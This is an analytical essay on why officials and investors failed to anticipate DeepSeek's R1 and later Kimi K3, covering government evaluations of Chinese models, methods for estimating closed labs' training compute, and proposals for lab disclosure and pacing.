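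Collecting information about DeepSeek's methods was the smallest obstacle for intelligence agencies, because the company had published them. The agencies would have needed secret sources to learn how many chips DeepSeek had or when R1 first worked. American officials made allegations about its chips in the spring and summer of 2025, but those don't show what the agencies had collected by January of that year.

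The best evidence about analysis comes from the Pentagon. The Cipher Brief cites reports that Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024, and infers that some national security staff knew early what it could do. Bloomberg's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025) gives a different account. Military personnel began downloading an earlier release of DeepSeek's code that autumn, and security teams raised no concern because they did not realise it came from China. Staff used the new chatbot for at least two days in late January before the Pentagon began blocking it on the evening of 28 January.

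Bloomberg's account of the autumn downloads rests on one anonymous source. If it is right, the Pentagon had evidence on its own computers that its staff found DeepSeek's work useful, and the people who saw the downloads did not connect them with China. But their job was to look for security risks, not to forecast foreign AI. The Navy acted sooner than the rest of the Pentagon, banning DeepSeek on 24 January, three days before the market fell.

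There is also evidence that officials did not absorb the warnings they received. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said the assumption had been that "U.S. AI was far ahead". OpenAI's briefing had given some officials reason to question that assumption. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had also made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI its top recommendation of 2024, according to The Washington Times. But OpenAI had expected an American rival, and the commission's recommendation was too general to draw attention to DeepSeek.

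R1's release also came at a bad time, on the day of the US presidential inauguration, when many of the officials OpenAI had briefed were presumably leaving their jobs. Every, a technology newsletter, suggests that the inauguration helps explain why R1 got little notice until The New York Times covered it three days later.

Even a clear warning may change little. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned publicly that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Some carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, according to a House Homeland Security Committee report on Chinese AI models (2026).

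### Testing the list of signs

The Cipher Brief says that "the signs were there, if one knew where to look". A sign is useful only if it is more common among companies that are about to succeed than among the rest:

odds after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if the company will be first ÷ chance of the sign if it won't)

Suppose ten Chinese companies seem equally likely to be the first to match o1, so each has a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. An analyst can update those odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the winner would show a given sign divided by the probability that another company would. If all ten rent large offices, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If only three can show a working reasoning model, and the eventual winner is sure to be one of them, then two of the other nine companies can also show one, and the ratio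 is 1 ÷ (2/9) = 4.5. The odds for each of the three rise to 1 to 2, or a 33% chance.

Most of the signs the article cites are weak evidence. Chinese media profiles from 2023 described DeepSeek's "massive" premises of 1,950 square metres, which would hold about 195 people at ten square metres each. The profiles also reported that DeepSeek was pursuing artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most tasks. That showed it was more than a hedge fund's side project, but other start-ups had the same goal.

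The article also mentions DeepSeek's location in Zhongguancun, a technology district in Beijing. It then says that the company is headquartered in Hangzhou, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and that analysts following China's AI policies would have known to watch that city. Hangzhou reimburses AI developers for up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) of computing a year, enough for about six training runs like V3's. But Alibaba is also based in Hangzhou, and its Qwen model had better scores than DeepSeek's in autumn 2024, so an analyst who started with the city would probably have picked Alibaba.

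China's 2017 AI strategy, which CSIS quotes, set 2025 as the year by which some Chinese AI technologies should reach a world-leading level. The date turned out to be about right, but the strategy would have been no more help to officials. They could not have learned from it which company would get there, and governments miss many such targets.

The strongest sign in the Cipher Brief article is SemiAnalysis's earlier coverage of DeepSeek, which named the company and discussed its models. The article omits the November preview of R1, which was a better signal than anything on its list because few companies could have produced a working reasoning model by then. The Cipher Brief is right that signs existed, but an analyst relying on its list would have had little reason to single out DeepSeek from its Chinese rivals.

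### Priorities, rules and expertise

The Cipher Brief argues that the agencies still devote most of their collection and analysis to traditional security threats, and too little to economic competition. This may explain why they would overlook a hedge fund's offshoot that sold cheap access to chatbots. But Washington had restricted chip sales to China since 2022, partly because of AI's military uses, so Chinese AI as a whole was already a priority, and any neglect was of DeepSeek in particular.

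The article also blames the rules governing contact with American companies. Intelligence officers must go through a lot of bureaucracy to approach one, because the agencies treat the approach as "foreign intelligence collection". Looser rules might have helped if the officers had called Anthropic, which noticed V3 in December. But Anthropic's Jack Clark had already praised V2 in his public newsletter, which analysts could read without contacting the company.

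A lack of technical expertise is the most convincing of the proposed causes. DeepSeek's papers were public, but a reader needed training to see why a smaller key-value cache or 8-bit arithmetic mattered. The Cipher Brief article recommends annual public assessments of new technologies, more staff with security clearances at the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, and a larger role for a small technology office under the director of national intelligence. The Cipher Brief publishes opinion pieces by national security professionals, who may favour giving their field more people and authority. The case for expertise does not depend on their view, though, because outsiders with the right training did recognise DeepSeek's progress in 2024.

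CSIS's *What Happened at the Trump Administration’s Annual Threat Assessment Hearing?* describes plans in spring 2025 to shift more intelligence effort to drug cartels.

### The Huawei phone of 2023

Washington had been through something similar less than 17 months earlier. On 29 August 2023, while the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting Beijing, Huawei released its Mate 60 Pro phone. ChinaTalk's *Huawei's Breakthrough* (2023) reported that the phone probably contained an advanced chip made in China. The analysis firm TechInsights took one apart and confirmed that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made the processor with its second-generation 7-nanometre process. James explains in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that SMIC had used multiple patterning, which builds up fine detail by exposing a layer of the chip several times.

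Ben Thompson wrote in Stratechery that September that the phone "shouldn't be a surprise". SMIC was already on the second generation of its process, and people who understood chipmaking knew that multiple patterning could produce such chips without the newest machines. On 27 January 2025 he compared DeepSeek with the phone, writing that Washington had overreacted in 2023 because people there did not understand chipmaking, and that its alarm had led to wider export restrictions.

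Huawei's phone and DeepSeek drew similar reactions. Specialists saw a company making good use of known methods, while many commentators saw proof that the export controls had failed. The comparison is weaker for intelligence collection and analysis. Huawei was among the most closely watched companies in the world, but outsiders had to cut open its phone to confirm what was inside. Few officials were watching DeepSeek, even though it had described its methods in public.

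Thompson may also overstate the phone's effect on policy. The United States tightened its chip rules in October 2023, seven weeks after the phone's release. But officials had known about the flaw in the first rules since December 2022, so the phone may only have hastened the change. The ten-month delay is another case of a government knowing about a problem without acting on it.

### Official tests of Chinese models

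The clearest change after R1 came at the Commerce Department. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. It also told CAISI to assess how widely people used foreign AI and the state of international competition.

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. One American model also cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, despite DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". His summary was little help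 in judging how soon DeepSeek might catch up, because a single comparison cannot show whether a gap is growing or shrinking.

CAISI later estimated the gap in time. It borrowed a method from school testing that gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and test difficulties that best fit all the results, then finds when American models reached the Chinese model's ability. Using this method, CAISI (2026) put V4-Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months, and much of the difference came from the choice of tests.

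| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science (public) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025, mathematics (public) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PortBench, rewriting software in another language (private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract reasoning (semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |

V4-Pro came close to the American models on well-known tests but fell far behind on tests that developers could not have seen or had little chance to prepare for. The head of CAISI's parent department had already declared American dominance, but CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA result, so its estimate deserves some trust.

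The evaluations also became much faster.

| Model | Release | CAISI published results | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 days |
| V4-Pro | 24 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 7 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026, cyber abilities only | 7 days |

The first delay happened partly because CAISI did not have this task until July 2025. By 2026, an official in Warner's position could get an answer to his question within a week.

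### Whether anyone saw Kimi K3 coming

Testing a model after its release can help people judge what may come next, though it is too late to warn them of that release. In November 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, and noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at that level. Anyone who read that evaluation would have had reason to watch Moonshot eight months before it released Kimi K3. CAISI had published no comparable evaluation naming DeepSeek before R1.

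The timing still surprised people. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, including CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4-Pro. If Kimi K3 had also been eight months behind, it would have matched the American models of mid-November 2025. Instead, it placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June 2026, in an Arena ranking of text models. It also beat newer American models at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website or app that users see.

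O'Brien's *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* (2026) compared the reaction to Kimi K3 with the panic over DeepSeek, but also quoted the analyst Patrick Moorhead, who called it an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the earlier one. Official tests gave Moorhead some support. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest American models averaged 20 successes.

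Kimi K3 was therefore almost level with the frontier in one skill and well behind in another. Policymakers who relied on a single figure of eight months were averaging over such differences. They were also applying an estimate for DeepSeek's model to a later model from another company.

The British institute, AISI, had found signs that the gap was narrowing. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that AISI put two recent Chinese open-weight models, including V4-Pro, four to seven months behind closed models in cyber abilities, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. But AISI's analysis mentioned plans to test Kimi K3, so it came out too late to warn the public about that model.

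American officials seemed to know more about how Moonshot worked than they had about DeepSeek. On 22 July, six days after Kimi K3's release, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model. He described an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, according to Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. He also accused the company of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand (Quartz, 2026). Moonshot denied distilling American models, according to CNN's *What is China’s Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled* (2026). China's commerce ministry also rejected the charge, in a statement summarised in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

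If Kratsios was right, the government had detailed information, but he did not say whether it had this information before the release. Some of it may have come from American companies, which can see suspicious accounts on their own services. Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026) linked a similar White House memo in April to information from such companies. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that the Action Plan had called for a centre through which companies and government could share such information. The centre would have provided something close to the contact with industry that The Cipher Brief had wanted, but its purpose was to stop copying, and analysts cannot judge how good a company's next model will be just from knowing that the company is copying.

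Some of the older weaknesses remained. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). In November the House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. It grouped some of its recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". Two years earlier, Pentagon security teams reportedly watched staff download DeepSeek's code but did not realise where it came from.

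## What the same methods would show about a lab that publishes little

Outsiders could check V3's cost because DeepSeek had published the model's weights, architecture, token count, GPU-hours and training methods. The leading American developers publish far less. They sell access to their best models without releasing the weights, and seldom say how big a model is or how much text it was trained on. Removing DeepSeek's disclosures one at a time, cumulatively, is one way to see how well the same checks would work on such a company.

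### Taking the disclosures away

Without the papers on methods, the cost calculation would still work, because it needs only parameters, tokens and GPU-hours. But observers would have found the result harder to believe without knowing about DeepSeek's 8-bit training or its way of hiding communication delays between chips. They would also have lacked the best advance evidence of R1, and the Hong Kong group could not have tried the recipe within a week.

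If DeepSeek had also withheld the GPU-hours, the rule of six would still give 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3's main training, but outsiders would have to guess the utilisation to convert that into dollars. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for this kind of training and $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. On those assumptions, and using the H800's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, V3's main training cost between $4 million and $18 million. DeepSeek's own figure of $5.3 million is near the bottom of that range. Outsiders would also not know the size of the cluster, which provides the only firm minimum for the number of newer chips DeepSeek had. DeepSeek withheld about this much for V4, publishing parameters and tokens but no chip type or GPU-hours.

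If DeepSeek had also not published V3's token count, observers could still have worked out its 37 billion active parameters from the released files. But if they could only narrow the training text to between 10 and 40 trillion tokens, their compute estimates would have ranged from 2.2 × 10²⁴ to 8.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Without the weights, people can test the model only by sending their questions to the developer's own service, and the developer can change the model at any time. They also can't check any parameter count the developer reports.

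Last, suppose the developer stops describing the architecture. The active parameters might now lie between 30 and 300 billion:

6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

6 × 300 billion × 40 trillion = 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The highest estimate is 40 times the lowest. With uncertainty about utilisation and price included, the cost could be anywhere from $2 million to $400 million. That range excludes research compute, which usually costs several times as much as the final run.

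| Withheld so far | Capability | Cost of V3's main training | Chips | Speed of catching up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Anyone can test it | $5.3 million | At least 2,048 H800s | Release dates, and papers that hint at the next model |
| Methods | Anyone can test it | $5.3 million | At least 2,048 H800s | Release dates |
| GPU-hours and cluster size | Anyone can test it | $4 million to $18 million | Generation only, from traces in the weights | Release dates |
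| Token count | Anyone can test it | $3 million to $50 million | Generation only, from traces in the weights | Release dates |
| Weights | Testable through the developer's service | $3 million to $50 million, if the stated size is true | Nothing | Release dates |
| Architecture | Testable through the developer's service | $2 million to $400 million | Nothing | Release dates |

As a lab publishes less, outsiders can measure capability and the speed of catching up for longest, because those measurements depend on using the model and knowing when it appeared. The November 2024 preview of R1 was a real example of the bottom row, and users still confirmed its strength in mathematics within a day.

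An observer faced with a 40-fold range might pick the middle. The geometric midpoint is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3.5 times what V3 used.

### Guessing compute from test scores

Researchers can estimate a closed model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI plots the scores of models whose training compute is known, fits a curve, and uses it to estimate how much compute would normally produce the closed model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks. To test the method, it treated models with known compute as if they were closed and estimated their compute from the other models.

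| Model | Actual training FLOP | Estimate from scores | Estimate ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, which is good for a method that needs nothing from the developer. The largest error was for DeepSeek. The method assumes that a closed model is about as efficient as the models used to fit the curves, so it overestimates the resources used by an unusually efficient developer.

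This method also fails for reasoning models, whose scores depend on how long they reason and how much reinforcement learning they received. Epoch AI does not use it for these models, and its list of large models gives no figure for o1 or o3. When Epoch AI has to guess the training time and hardware, it labels the result "speculative". According to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database, such an entry may be wrong by a factor of 31 in either direction. The 40-fold range above allows for an error of only about a factor of 6 in either direction.

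### Estimates that a company later corrected

Closed developers occasionally reveal enough to check an outside guess. In early 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick, who had just published an article about new models, that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Willison (2025) posted Mollick's note reporting this. Epoch AI used Anthropic's remarks about cost to estimate the model's training compute at between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range.

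On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a broader correction in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Anthropic had trained most of the models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many with considerably less. The models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP included some that were the most capable in the world when they came out.

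Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of this kind on the forum LessWrong, compared the statement with his own numbers the next day. He was replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread about what the disclosure meant for international agreements. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and trained on 120 tokens for each, or 78 trillion in all. After reading Kaplan he thought 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each were more likely, which makes 27 trillion. The rule of six gives:

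6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Nesov's estimate fell by three-quarters, and he had to change his assumptions about number formats and utilisation to keep the model consistent with Anthropic's prices and profit margins. The new numbers are still guesses, because Anthropic gave a ceiling for "most" models without naming them, and many combinations of size and data fit under it. Nesov pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded it.

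The estimates for V2, R1 and probably Opus 4 were therefore all three to five times too high. A handful of cases cannot establish a rule, and Epoch AI's method put Llama 3.1 405B too low. But there is reason to expect overestimates, because outsiders learn how much compute a capability needs from models whose details are public, and a leading developer's unpublished methods are likely to be better than the ones used in those models. People who insisted in January 2025 that DeepSeek must have hidden most of V3's cost made the same mistake, even though DeepSeek had published the methods that explained the low cost.

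Kaplan's statement is hard to check, and Anthropic stood to benefit from it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet, Anthropic had been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵, and the disclosure supported its case that the current threshold misses capable models. Still, a company trying to impress investors or frighten rivals would have had more reason to exaggerate its compute than to understate it.

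### Where closed labs are easier to see

DeepSeek described its training runs but said little about its chip stock, whereas the big American laboratories hide their runs but reveal a good deal about their total resources because they have to raise money and build data centres. OpenAI has disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

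Observers can learn almost nothing about a single model from such totals. At V3's speed and DeepSeek's price of $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $160 million, or 1.6% of what Anthropic spent in that quarter. The company could have doubled or halved the size of its runs without any visible change in its spending.

Denain and Wu called the documents companies produce to list their shares the best source they had found on research compute, and expected more when OpenAI and Anthropic went public. DeepSeek has not had to produce such a document.

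### What full publication would leave out

Even a company that published everything about its released models would be describing the past. DeepSeek's V3 report mentioned an R1 model that the company was already using, and outsiders still do not know when that model first worked. Anthropic's delay was much longer in one case. Kaplan published the company's record of pretraining loss, including Claude 1's, three years and nine months after Anthropic released Claude 1 in March 2023.

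Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's losses on 22 November 2026. Kaplan noted that labs "rarely share this kind of data" and responded with Anthropic's losses, along with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

Anthropic's figures included three unreleased models. 机器之心 reports that the best public Claude model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, while an internal model from September scored 181.8 and one from November scored 186.3. Anyone who judged Anthropic by its products in early December therefore missed that it had had a better model for over two months. OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November with a lower loss than its best public one.

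Loss alone would have misled people too:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss, but o3 was far more capable because of its reinforcement learning. Similarly, an observer who knew only the loss of DeepSeek's base model could not have distinguished V3 from R1, because both were trained from it.

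Outsiders also can't learn much from a lab's publications about how much its own AI speeds up its research. This matters for forecasting because a company whose models do much of the research may improve faster than its past record suggests. Outsiders have tried to detect the effect in benchmark scores. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread opened in 2024 and still in use, nostalgebraist (2024) compares OpenAI's models, which began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, with Anthropic's, which did so in late 2025. Many people attributed Anthropic's change to coding agents that help with research, but nostalgebraist suspects it was the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made a year earlier. The scores fit both explanations, but a gain from automated research could keep growing, while one from adopting a new method may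 happen only once.

Losses are not conclusive evidence either. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, with no matching acceleration in capability scores. Researchers disagree about why, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

### Proposals to supply the missing facts

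Most of the proposals come from a debate about pacing, or slowing AI development enough for safety work to keep up. They would also help outsiders judge a developer.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how much of their AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Anthropic published its own numbers for all three. It wanted to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The measure of research automation is the most valuable of the three for forecasting, because outside testing cannot replace it. It is also the easiest to fudge, because a company has to decide whether research counts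 as done by AI when a person sets the task and an agent does the rest. Anthropic considers compute among the easiest inputs to verify.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could report its compute use. The company would log every job with its GPU-hours, chip type, model and purpose, auditors would check the log, and the public would see the totals. In one of the paper's examples, research to make models more capable takes 66% of the compute. If DeepSeek had published such totals for 2024, nobody would have had to guess how much research it did beyond what the $5.576 million covered.

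Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand companies with a strong motive to cheat. With extra safeguards, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. Classifying each job is a harder problem. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say they think the boundaries are too fuzzy for an exact definition, and they expect companies to relabel their work to avoid any limit. They would therefore rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that matters. This problem is much less serious for an observer who only wants a rough estimate of a company's research budget, because total GPU-hours do not depend on the labels.

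In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) asks companies to publish their own measurements of algorithmic progress. Some methods save little compute in a small model but a lot in a large one. Only the companies have run large experiments, so outsiders who can afford only small ones may underrate a method like DeepSeek's.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require evaluators inside frontier laboratories, as well as risk assessments and outside testing. Anthropic had already said that it would admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Evaluators could test unreleased models and see when a result first appeared, which outsiders could not learn from published documents in time.

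Each of these measures has a drawback. Logging and auditing every job would burden a company of DeepSeek's size more than it would Anthropic. Detailed publication also helps competitors, as DeepSeek's own papers did. Evaluators bound by confidentiality avoid that problem, but only governments learn what they find, so investors in January 2025 would have been no better informed.

Others object to who is proposing the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that people outside Amodei's company received his proposals coolly. This is a good reason for someone other than the laboratories to choose the evaluators and define the measures, but not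 a good reason to leave the facts unpublished, since secrecy helps a leading company at least as much as disclosure does.

Foreign laboratories are the hardest case, because no American law would have put an evaluator inside DeepSeek. The problem is harder still because, by Kaplan's figures, 10,000 H800s running at the speed DeepSeek reached with V3 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 11 months. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had that many H800s. A commenter in backslashN's thread concluded that secret projects would be easier than advocates of international agreements had assumed. Nesov was less worried, because he thinks the most capable models still need more compute than that.

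Disclosure rules for American companies would still have improved the American side of the comparison. Observers misjudged DeepSeek's position partly because they did not know what Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost or how long OpenAI had had o1, both of which American companies knew.

### Whether the problem was attention

This may be the wrong lesson to draw from DeepSeek. The company published its methods, its costs and a working preview, and most investors and officials did not look. If the problem was inattention, making laboratories publish more would only produce more unread documents.

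The objection is right about the market fall and about most officials. A disclosure law would not have stopped investors from discovering the number on a Sunday evening, a month after it was published.

Even observers who were paying attention made errors. SemiAnalysis had followed DeepSeek for months but still misjudged why the R1 paper left out its compute. Epoch AI read the same paper closely, but its estimate of how many answers R1-Zero had generated was off by a factor of nearly a hundred. DeepSeek had published nothing on either point. Both observers were much more accurate about V3, which DeepSeek had described in detail.

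Anthropic is a better test because it gets plenty of attention. Investors, rivals, governments and hobbyists study each Claude model within hours of its release, yet outside estimates of the compute behind the models stayed too high until the company corrected them. An investor who followed DeepSeek closely in December 2024 would have known V3's training cost to within a factor of two. Nesov put the same effort into studying Claude, but he cut his estimate by three-quarters after reading one post, and he still has to guess how big the models are.
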